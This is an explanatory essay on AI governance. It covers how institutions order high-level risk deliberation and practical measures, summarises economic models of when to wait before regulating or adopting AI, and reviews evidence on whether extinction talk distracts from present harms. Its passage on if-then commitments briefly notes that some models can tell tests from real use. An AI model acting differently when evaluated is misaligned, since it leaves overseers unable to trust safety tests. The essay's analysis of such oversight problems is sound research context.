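# Discussing AI Risk and Acting on It: How Institutions Order High-Level Deliberation and Practical Measures

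## What are the two kinds of work, and why does their order matter?

Governments, international bodies and AI companies deal with the risks of artificial intelligence in two ways. They discuss what advanced AI could do to society as a whole, through summits, studies and negotiations. They also change how developers test and release particular systems, and how customers may use them. Most of this work concerns general-purpose AI, such as the models behind ChatGPT or Claude, which can write text, program a computer or answer scientific questions. Because these models improve within months while deliberation about large risks takes years, anyone responsible for them has to decide how far to settle the large questions before taking practical steps.

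Top-down risk discussion starts from what could go wrong for society as a whole and derives priorities and rules from it. One example is the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where government representatives met with academics, companies and civil society groups. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the countries present, along with the EU and the UN, agreed to support a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. That assessment is another example. Its second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), draws on over 100 experts to describe what general-purpose AI can do, which risks arise at the frontier of its abilities and how people might manage them, but it makes no specific policy recommendations.

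Operational action immediately changes how people test, release, use, monitor or report on AI systems. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it released its model Claude Opus 4 under a stricter tier of its own safety rules. Its tests had not shown that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but the company could not rule out that further tests would. AI providers also take operational action when they detect accounts linked to known attackers and block them before they can send a harmful request. Whether work counts as discussion or action depends on its result and has little to do with who does it. A ministry is discussing risk when it publishes a list of feared outcomes, and acting on it when it orders developers to report attacks made with their models.

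The two kinds of work reflect two professional habits, which Artemis Seaford, who works on safety at an AI startup, described at a panel in July 2025. Silicon Valley engineers, she said, start with a problem, build the smallest solution that works and improve it later, while human rights lawyers and older institutions start with principles (Digital Watch, *Laying the foundations for AI governance*, 2025, transcript). She thought regulation was the best place for the two groups to meet, and added that this takes time.

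### Distant and present risks

Discussion and action can each address present or distant risks, as the table shows.

| | Top-down risk discussion | Operational action |
|---|---|---|
| **Distant or uncertain risk** | Experts assess how people might lose control of future AI systems | A developer tests a model for weapons knowledge before release and adds filters |
| **Present harm** | Economists debate whether AI is already costing young workers jobs | A provider blocks the accounts of known attackers |

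Practical measures can come before agreement on the size of a risk, as in the weapons case. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. They report that experts disagree over how much this matters, because a novice would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models in 2025, while experts still disagreed.

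Jobs are the reverse case. Early evidence in the same assessment shows no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. Economists disagree about what will follow, and a debate like this can run for years without anyone adopting a measure, even if some workers are already being harmed. Researchers also disagree about whether attention to distant risks weakens action on present harms. That dispute is about which subject deserves the effort, while the question of how to order deliberation and practical measures arises for both.

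### Why timing is hard

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that the power to change a technology shrinks as knowledge of it grows. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma, and it is much of the reason the order of work matters. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his explanation that people at first know too little about a technology's harmful consequences to justify controlling it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

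*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains why a technology becomes harder to control as it spreads. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and concrete, and they go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and diffuse. A young technology also keeps changing, so its effects become visible only after companies have deployed it at scale and people have built habits around it. By then, a group of people has an interest in keeping it. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of the leading AI systems. They also point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, after its release. Cars became harder to control over decades, whereas much of the control over an open-weight model is lost in a day.

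*Social Control of Technological Risks* suggests, with evidence from pollution, civil aviation and nuclear power, that the dilemma is less disabling in practice than its starkest form implies. New machines often do harm through well-understood mechanisms, so regulators can identify a pollutant without understanding everything new in the engine that emits it. They usually act late, after millions of dirty cars are on the road, and then catch up. Aviation and nuclear power fail less predictably, but a limited number of competent organisations run them and can build in several layers of protection. The article counts catching up as success only where the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible. It also lists the cases that have gone worse, including technologies with diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities, a description that fits general-purpose AI well.

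Collingridge did not think the dilemma insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues against fatalistic readings of him. He advised keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to repair. He called the expense of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". When nobody can estimate that expense beforehand, he favoured options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes less. A legislature could apply the same test to a proposed AI rule. However, Genus and Stirling note that Collingridge never explained how to determine who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could gain real influence against powerful interests. Any government faces the same difficulty when it decides whom to invite to a discussion of AI risk.

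A government may know what it wants to do and still act too slowly. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines this pacing problem as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, adds in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that safety research trails capabilities and that technical standards take too long. In that report, Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complained that the international standard on AI risk management had taken four to five years. By comparison, Bengio and colleagues report that in one year the coding tasks AI agents could reliably complete grew from ones that take a human programmer under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour.

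Legislating faster would not solve the problem alone, because parliaments would still not know what risks lie ahead. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, said on a panel transcribed by Digital Watch that regulators sometimes assume the companies know. When his team asked the companies, they said they did not know either, which he called "joint ignorance".

The evidence dilemma is that acting early and waiting both carry risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that measures based on limited evidence may be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or make mitigation impossible if capabilities advance suddenly. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues add that early action can be harmful and can entrench an ineffective intervention. A poor rule may therefore become as hard to remove as a poor technology, a reason for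 caution that Collingridge's admirers sometimes overlook.

Google DeepMind's researchers respond to the dilemma by working on some risks now and deferring others until more is known about the relevant capabilities. Their paper on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), accepts that precautions taken on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. This approach depends heavily on their stated premise that progress does not usually come in large jumps so long as computing power and other inputs grow continuously. If a dangerous ability did arrive in one step, the deferred work would start too late. Economists have built formal models of this choice between waiting and acting.

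### Four possible orders

An institution can discuss first, act first, do both at once, or agree now on what will trigger action later. One way to compare these options is to imagine a government learning that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little human oversight, may soon conduct cyberattacks without human help.

Suppose the warning comes at the end of 2025, the latest point covered by the evidence Bengio and colleagues reviewed. In one competition, an AI agent had found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups were using general-purpose AI in their operations. It was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It was also unclear how much of the rise in attacks was due to AI, since better detection also raises the count.

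The argument for discussing first is that a rule has to fit the harm, and that states need some shared view of what they are trying to control when attacks cross borders. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued on the panel that scientific evidence could give divided governments and researchers a common language. Our government therefore invites security agencies, AI companies and foreign diplomats to settle whether AI agents favour attack or defence.

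The usual failure is that discussion produces no result. One participant in the discussions that ITU recorded lamented that at least five years of talks had produced no consensus on the right model of governance. The cyber talks could easily go the same way, because their central question is empirical and the participants lack the data to answer it. Bengio and colleagues note that incident reports and threat intelligence rarely allow anyone to attribute a trend to AI with confidence. More meetings will not improve the data unless someone starts collecting it. Delay also carries risk. In Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), the chair of the assessment judged that the ability of language models to help hackers had grown far faster than the ability to detect and block such use.

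A government that acts first can reduce harm before the experts agree, and the measure may produce evidence that discussion could not. The case for acting first is strongest where the problem is already clear. Seaford said that for scams, deepfakes and sexual imagery made without consent, industry needs to know where the limits are and who is responsible for upholding them. The case is weaker for a measure such as banning AI models from writing attack code, because the problem of autonomous cyberattack is less clear.

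The government may well have aimed its ban at the wrong problem. Defenders use the same methods to find and repair flaws in their own software, and Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions could slow them down. Attackers can run a capable open-weight model on their own machines, where no provider can monitor them. The ban would then most hinder the people it was meant to protect. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects this pattern from risk-based regulation in general, with firms redesigning their products around the legal categories and harm moving to places where monitoring is weaker. Paz argues from the theory of complex systems, so the paper gives a reason to look for displacement but doesn't measure how common it is. However, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Maas on the global governance of AI, observes that bans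 have historically been more effective, though their drafters must specify the harm they want to avoid, which the government cannot yet do in the cyber case.

A government that holds high-level talks and takes practical measures at the same time doesn't have to choose which comes first. For example, it could order AI companies to report attacks made with their models and, in the same month, send diplomats to negotiate over autonomous agents. Protection doesn't have to wait for the talks, and facts gathered through the measures can inform them.

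These two tracks may never inform each other. The companies report how many accounts they have blocked because that is easy to count. The diplomats need to know how often an agent carried out an attack without human help, but the reporting form has no line for that. Each office can meet its own targets for years while this gap remains. The risk is realistic, given that Bengio and colleagues already find that information sharing is fragmented among developers, the firms that deploy their models and infrastructure providers. Parallel work needs someone with the authority to rewrite the form when the diplomats' question changes.

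The remaining order is to agree now on what will trigger action later. People may find it easier to accept a burdensome response before they know whose model will trigger it, and they lose less time once the evidence arrives. Such an agreement is called an if-then commitment, and the level of ability that triggers it is called a capability threshold. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* presents such arrangements as a possible way to reduce the evidence dilemma. Some prescribe a specific mitigation when new evidence of risk appears, while others require developers to show that a model is safe before they release it. For cyberattacks, the government and the companies might agree that if an agent breaks into a protected test network without human help, its developer will offer the relevant functions only to vetted defenders. Some developers already restrict certain products in this way.

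The typical failure here is that somebody rewrites the threshold for action when it is about to be reached. Often the developer that the threshold would constrain also wrote it. Bengio and colleagues find that most risk management initiatives remain voluntary, and they know of no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. The test results are also open to dispute. A model may score too high because its training data contained the test, or too low because the testers failed to draw out what it can do, and some models can distinguish a test from real use. A developer might therefore revise a threshold in good faith because it thinks the test was poor, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether the developer was backing away from its commitment.

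## When does it pay to wait for more knowledge before acting?

Waiting is worthwhile if it brings knowledge that would change the decision, and brings it early enough to use. Whether a real case meets those conditions depends on a few quantities, and modest changes in them can reverse the answer.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a government thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI system is hazardous. If it is hazardous and no rule is in place, the harm will cost society £150 million. A rule that prevents the harm costs £10 million, mostly because it stops firms from doing some useful things.

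If the government acts now, it pays 10 whether or not the hazard is real. If it simply waits, it has a 90% chance of paying nothing and a 10% chance of paying 150, so its expected cost is 0.1 × 150 = 15. Acting now is therefore better, even though the hazard is probably not real.

The government could also monitor the systems and adopt the rule only if it finds something. Monitoring costs 2 and catches the hazard in time with probability q. If the hazard is real, society then pays 10 for the rule when monitoring succeeds and 150 when it fails. The expected cost is

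2 + 0.1 × [10q + 150(1 − q)] = 17 − 14q.

This is less than 10 when q exceeds 0.5, so a monitor that catches the hazard more than half the time is better than an immediate rule. A monitor that catches it less than one time in seven is worse than waiting without a monitor, because it costs more than it saves.

The value of waiting depends heavily on whether the government can act in time. Suppose the monitors notice a real hazard with probability 0.8, and the government, once warned, gets a rule into force before the harm with probability 0.6. Then q is only 0.48, and acting now is again slightly better than waiting. This government would gain more from a faster legislature than from better monitoring.

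If nobody can repeal the early rule, firms keep obeying it for years after everyone has learned that the hazard was imaginary, and its total cost is 20. Waiting without monitoring still costs 15, so it is now better than acting early. Monitoring is also better than the early rule, however bad the monitors are, provided that a rule written after a warning still costs 10.

The hazard is the same in both versions of the example. A government has reason to act early when the harm would be irreversible, but it also has reason to wait if the rule would be hard to undo, so it has to weigh one against the other. It can sometimes shift the balance by making the rule easier to reverse. If the early rule lapsed after three years unless the legislature renewed it, its cost would fall back towards 10, and acting now might again be the better choice.

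The example leaves out several complications. It has only one decision, so the hazard can't grow while the government waits. Everyone agrees on the 0.1. The benefits of the technology appear only as the cost of the rule, and firms have no interests of their own. The monitors can also find the hazard without anyone using the system. Economists have built models that include these complications.

### Learning as time passes

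In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) asked how quickly society should adopt a technology that raises growth but may prove disastrous. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. They suggest, for example, that schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

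In this model, knowledge comes only from the passage of time. Let μ be the probability that there will ever be a disaster, and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive if there is one, so that λ = 0.05 means an average wait of 20 years. Each year without a disaster lowers μ slightly, at the rate λμ(1 − μ). If μ starts at 0.2, it falls to about 0.08 after 20 such years and 0.03 after 40.

A planner who cares about the whole of society lets a sector switch when

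αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)].

The left side is what the sector gains each year from switching. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. The product μλ is the chance per year that the disaster arrives, and η is the chance that the sector then can't switch back. The bracket is the loss to a sector that gets stuck, which is the old output it gave up plus the amount by which damage exceeds new output. Here δ is the damage per unit of quality, gₙ and gₒ are the growth rates of the two technologies, and ρ is the planner's discount rate. Dividing by ρ − g turns a growing yearly amount into a present value. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that ρ is larger than gₙ, and that δ is at least as large as α, so that every sector that can switch back after a disaster should.

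Early on, when μ is high, only sectors with little potential for damage pass this test. As years go by without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so more sectors pass. If all sectors had switched at the start and a disaster had followed, many would have been stuck with the new technology. Gradual adoption lets society enjoy some of the gains while it learns how likely a disaster is. Adoption typically starts slowly and accelerates once a disaster looks unlikely.

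In this model, it is often better to adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly, for two reasons. Damage is proportional to the technology's quality, so a technology that improves quickly also becomes dangerous quickly. And when growth is high, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices little of it. In the formula, the damage term grows without limit as gₙ approaches ρ.

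In a numerical example from Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), an earlier version of the paper, the old technology grows at 2% a year, the planner discounts at 4%, μ starts at 0.2, λ is 0.05, half the sectors get stuck, and damage ranges from one to five times output. Full adoption then takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6%, and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%. Putting the same numbers into the condition above shows that the faster technology enters its first sector after about nine years rather than 18, and its adoption falls behind only later.

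Those durations are illustrations, and the authors urge caution in interpreting their conclusions. They chose the initial 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters. The slowing effect of growth also depends on damage rising with capability and outweighing the benefits. They note that if regulation could prevent misuse, faster adoption might become optimal.

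Firms adopt too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Call that part γ. A firm applies the planner's test with γ in place of δ, and switches sooner. A tax on use would correct this if it equalled the expected damage that the firm ignores,

μλη(δ − γ)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ),

but that amount differs from sector to sector. A single tax for everyone delays all the firms and leaves their order unchanged, because those with the lowest γ still go first. Social media shows why the order matters. Disinformation made with AI may be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platform, so the platform would adopt early under any uniform tax, when it ought to be among the last.

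Their alternative in the 2023 version is to let low-damage sectors choose freely and bar high-damage sectors until a set date. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than no regulation, as long as firms bear less than the full damage. Such a rule is much easier for a government than setting the right tax for every sector, though the government must still know which sectors are dangerous.

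### Learning from use

People learn very little about some harms by waiting. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once millions use it. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, builds a simple model of this case and reaches a different conclusion about delay.

The model has two periods. In each, society chooses how widely to adopt AI, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (everybody). Full adoption brings a benefit b and, if the AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The prior probability of harm is again μ. If the AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this after the first period equals the adoption level in that period, so society learns nothing if nobody adopts it.

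Suppose first that society can reverse adoption. Adopting fully in the first period is then worth

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b,

where β is the weight on the second period (Gans writes δ). The first two terms are the immediate benefit less the expected damage. The last is the later benefit, which society collects only if the AI proves harmless, because otherwise it stops using it. Let b = 1, d = 5 and β = 0.9. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile only if μ is below 0.2. The chance to learn raises that limit to about 0.32. (The January 2024 manuscript has a sign slip in its formula for the limit; this figure follows from the expression above.) A regulator who expects AI to do more harm than good this year may therefore still want people to use it, since a year of use would settle the matter.

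If adoption is irreversible, society still learns from use but cannot undo adoption in response to what it learns. With the same numbers, immediate full adoption is right only if μ is at most about 0.12. Above that, a regulator who is still optimistic (b > μd) holds some adoption back, and one who is mildly pessimistic may allow a limited trial. The table shows how the chance to learn changes adoption in the first period.

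| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm shows only in use** | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may adopt some |
| **Evidence comes from a laboratory or with time** | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

On this account, waiting is no longer worthwhile when harm can be discovered only through use, people can return to what they used before, and the possible damage is moderate. Even with reversible adoption, raising the damage d from 5 to 100 would lower the limit on μ from 0.32 to just under 0.02. Learning from use suits the harms Gans mainly has in mind, such as misinformation or lost jobs, much better than it suits a catastrophe.

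Spending on limiting damage also changes the case for adopting early. Where people learn from use and can reverse adoption, better cyber defences or social insurance make discovering harm less valuable, which weakens the case for early adoption. Where evidence comes from a laboratory and adoption is irreversible, the same spending makes early adoption safer.

*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024), an article for a general audience, recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) develops a version of this idea. A developer can give its system to a limited group of users before general release, and a larger group makes the test more likely to reveal something. Such tests are valuable when uncertainty is high and deployment is reversible. The regulator first decides whether to allow release or require a test,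 then uses any test results to decide whether the system may be released more widely.

They find that taxes can't replace this procedure, because developers disagree with regulators and with one another about how dangerous their products are, and regulators can't observe what developers believe. Their example of a limited release is Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the risks before wider deployment. A developer may run such a test voluntarily, but in their model it won't test and release in the way that is best for society, because others bear much of the harm.

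### A limit that moves with the evidence

In practice, people learn about AI both by using it and by studying it over time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two in one model. In each period t, a firm chooses a level of technology, ℓ, which can represent the scale of either development or deployment. The firm can raise ℓ or keep it constant, but can never lower it. Raising ℓ reveals information but risks scaling up something dangerous. Keeping it constant also reveals information but delays the benefits.

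The technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which at first. Society's payoff is v, which rises with ℓ if the technology is good and falls with ℓ if it is bad. The firm's payoff is g(v), where g increases and curves upwards. This shape fits a firm that captures an outsized share of the gains or escapes part of the losses. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and perhaps much more.

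Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator uses only its own information to work out how it would raise ℓ if it ran the technology itself, and makes that path the cap. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. The regulator might, for instance, allow a doubling of scale this year and another next year unless tests find a stated danger. Bad news can stop the cap from rising, but it can't reverse a level already reached.

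Their first theorem shows that the speed limit is robust, meaning that no policy has a better worst case when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. One possibility is that the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't. In that case no policy can do better than the regulator's own chosen path, so no policy can guarantee a better result than that. The speed limit always does at least this well, because a firm under the cap can depart from the regulator's path only by going slower. The firm slows down when it wants to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives. Since it is more willing to take risks than society, any danger that makes it slow down is also reason enough for society to want the slower pace.

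The second theorem concerns a government's temptation to change its policy later. A regulator may do best to announce a tough policy but then have reason to drop it, because by then the firm has already acted and the regulator knows more. Among the policies that have the robust guarantee for all these firms, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace, provided the number of technology levels is finite. The theorem assumes that the regulator pursues society's interest throughout, so it doesn't rule out a government raising the cap in response to lobbying.

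Neither theorem implies that the right limit is slow. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged with hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments had been premature, because scaling had since taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. That reading of three years' evidence is reasonable if a dangerous system's risks would have become apparent by then. They leave open where a limit should be, who should set it and how anyone would enforce it.

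### Time as a way to produce safety

In the models so far, waiting helps people discover whether a danger exists. It can also give them time to reduce one. Li Gan of Texas A&M University (not to be confused with Joshua Gans) studies this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026). A laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable and research that makes it safer. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and the chance per month that it happens, if it hasn't happened yet, is

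hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the best model. It runs from 0, when AI can fully automate software engineering, to 1, when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. F rises at speed v (not the payoff v above). The function h(F) is the danger, each month, of operating a model with capability F, and k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger from the current model and every later one.

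Slowing down can raise or lower the risk in this equation. A slower laboratory takes the same steps, so the total danger from steps doesn't change, but it spends longer operating models that are already dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing, permanently giving capability research a smaller share of computing power would raise the risk. This result depends partly on Gan's assumption that the danger ends when F reaches 1, which leaves out any benefit from postponing whatever comes afterwards. In the ordinary case, where safety research works, delay helps by adding knowledge.

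A regulator in the model promises to cap the monthly hazard and to delay no stage of development by more than 12 months, so that a rival can't overtake. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan fits the model to judgments published by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that puts the chance of catastrophe at 75% if development runs at full speed for 18 months.

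On those figures, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the cap if the laboratory had no safety knowledge. Cutting the hazard by that factor takes at least 17.2 months with all computing power in safety research, and the deadline allows 30 months for everything. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan's fitted value, no plan can meet both the cap and the deadline. At 0.69 times that value, the laboratory can meet both by spending the first year on safety research alone and then following its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and safety research can have the rest. This plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get no service until month 30 and lose 13% of the value of five years' services.

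The best time for safety research depends on another comparison. An extra month of pause reduces total hazard by about

mA − w,

where m is the knowledge a month of research adds, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the monthly hazard of standing still with the current model. At the start, A is large and w is tiny, so a month is worth a lot. Later, w has grown and little of the hazard remains ahead. With research at its usual share of computing power, a pause stops paying at about month 16 of the 18.

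Delaying safety research can be better if stronger models make it more productive and earlier findings stop applying to newer systems. Gan tests both changes with a 12-month pause. If productivity triples over the period, it is still best to begin the pause immediately. If half of all safety knowledge loses its value, the best time to begin moves to month 2, with almost no gain. If both happen, it moves to month 9, and the chance of catastrophe falls by 48 percentage points instead of 45. The case for delay therefore depends on both conditions, and even then the advantage is small. A late pause also can't make up for months in which the hazard has already exceeded the cap.

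Gan says explicitly that the magnitudes are judgments rather than estimates. Other forecasts of the risk from AI cited in the paper range from 5% to 25%, over longer periods. The required productivity stays the same when starting from a lower figure, but only because Gan lowers the cap in the same proportion.

### Which assumptions are least secure for AI?

Acemoglu and Lensman treat a lack of warnings as reassuring, as does Gans. How reassuring it should be depends on how likely a real danger was to be detected. The government in the worked example starts with a 10% probability that the hazard is real and then receives no warnings from its monitors. The probability falls to about 1% if the monitors would catch a real hazard nine times in ten, but only to 9% if they would catch it one time in ten. AI tests and incident reports are often too unreliable for a lack of warnings to be very reassuring.

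AI also keeps changing, so a year without incident with one AI model is weaker evidence about its successor, which may have abilities the old one lacked. Koh and Sanguanmoo account for this by letting information at a higher level change the meaning of what people saw at a lower one. Acemoglu and Lensman's model has a single fact to discover, which a disaster would take an average of 20 years to reveal in their example. Learning could be slower than that, and under their formula the tax eventually falls to zero only if the rate of learning (λ) is larger than the growth rate of capability (gₙ). Otherwise capability, and the damage it could do, grows faster than confidence that the technology is safe, and the tax must keep rising.

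Irreversibility is easier to judge, at least for a particular release. A company can withdraw an AI model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published. The same AI model can therefore warrant quick adoption if the company hosts it and caution if the company publishes the weights. Hosting it first would reveal some of its harms before the irreversible step. None of these theoretical models accounts for the difficulty of repealing rules, so they can't show when that difficulty is reason enough for a government to wait.

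The weakest assumption is that a regulator can act on what it learns. Gans's regulator withdraws a harmful technology as soon as the evidence arrives, Koh and Sanguanmoo's firms never exceed the cap, and Gan's laboratory obeys a limit on a hazard that nobody yet knows how to measure. Real regulators, who face the Collingridge dilemma, have less control. If a government lacks the legal power or political support to withdraw an AI system, adoption is irreversible in practice, even if it is technically reversible. In the example drawn from Gans, full adoption makes sense up to a 0.32 probability of harm if it can be reversed, but only up to 0.12 if it cannot.

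## Does discussion of distant risks weaken action on present harms?

The economists' models of waiting deal with one hazard at a time. A government faces several, with one set of officials and limited parliamentary time, so a long discussion of one hazard could delay action on another. Some researchers who study present harms believe that talk of human extinction has delayed action on those harms.

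They made the case most forcefully in 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published the open letter calling for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. On 31 March the Distributed AI Research Institute published a reply by the researchers who wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models (DAIR 2023). They objected that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. Companies were exploiting workers and taking data to build their products, synthetic media was spreading, and power was becoming concentrated in a few hands. They thought it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, one of them, Margaret Mitchell, called ignoring active harms a privilege that some people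 don't have.

In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) urged readers of *No need to wait for the future* to concentrate on today's problems instead of science fiction "dressed up as science". In June, the editors of the journal *Nature* made a similar appeal, using their headline to tell people to stop talking about AI doomsday. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) quotes the editors' charge that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

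These complaints combine three claims: that discussing distant risks draws public attention away from present harms, that it diverts money and researchers from them, and that it lets companies look responsible while avoiding duties they could meet now. Any of these could be true without the others, and evidence about public concerns is of little use in judging what companies ask of legislators.

### Public attention

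*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim about attention in three online survey experiments with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present problems, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ only in topic.

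Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings differed from the control group's.

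| Rating of immediate harms | First experiment to use it | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability** (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| **Likelihood** (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| **Impact** (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, only the rise of 0.18 in February was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that fits the critics' claim, narrowly missed significance (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June sample. In June, people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

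This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias or job losses, at least immediately afterwards. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, takes it as proof that the distraction claim is untrue, which goes too far. The critics were worried about months of news coverage, in which an article about extinction might take the place of one about biased software. The experiments could not test this, because the researchers chose what everyone read. Hoes was more careful in her comments to the University of Zurich than in the title of her article. She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

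Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker but supports the same conclusion. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites Google search trends showing that interest in AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew as extinction became a public topic. But interest in AI in general was growing after the release of ChatGPT, so interest in present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

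The risk of extinction may draw less public attention than present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They say that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation. If they are right, campaigners who care most about distant risks have a practical reason to talk about present ones.

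### Money and researchers

Donors spend a great deal on AI safety, the field most concerned with extreme risks. The funders listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* gave more than $500 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, the largest, gave $400 million in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. Manifund, which publishes the bulletin, warns that many of the figures are best guesses and that some money may be counted twice.

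Ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, have committed $500 million over five years to a programme on AI's effects on work, education, democracy and the arts, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. That averages $100 million a year, less than a fifth of what the safety funders gave in 2025. The foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI* reports that the programme's first round of grants totalled $18 million.

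The gap is large, but it doesn't show that one cause took money from the other. A donor who fears extinction might otherwise have funded work on pandemics and given nothing to research on algorithmic bias. Showing diversion would require finding donors who cut their support for work on present harms, or who would have started giving to it if the subject of extinction had never come up. The foundations' commitment came after the quarrel of 2023, which shows that work on present effects could still attract new money. These figures cover only philanthropy, not public budgets or what companies spend on their own staff.

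The best count for researchers comes from *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which used keywords to sort 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,874 were on safety, 2,959 were on ethics, and 609 combined the two. In the co-author network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field, and 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between the fields.

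The near-equal totals are evidence against the idea that safety had drawn most researchers away from the other field by 2025. They don't rule out a slower shift, because students who would once have studied discrimination may now choose safety, and the data would not record them as a loss. The two fields may also be less separate than the 83.1% suggests, since about half of authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both.

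### Company duties

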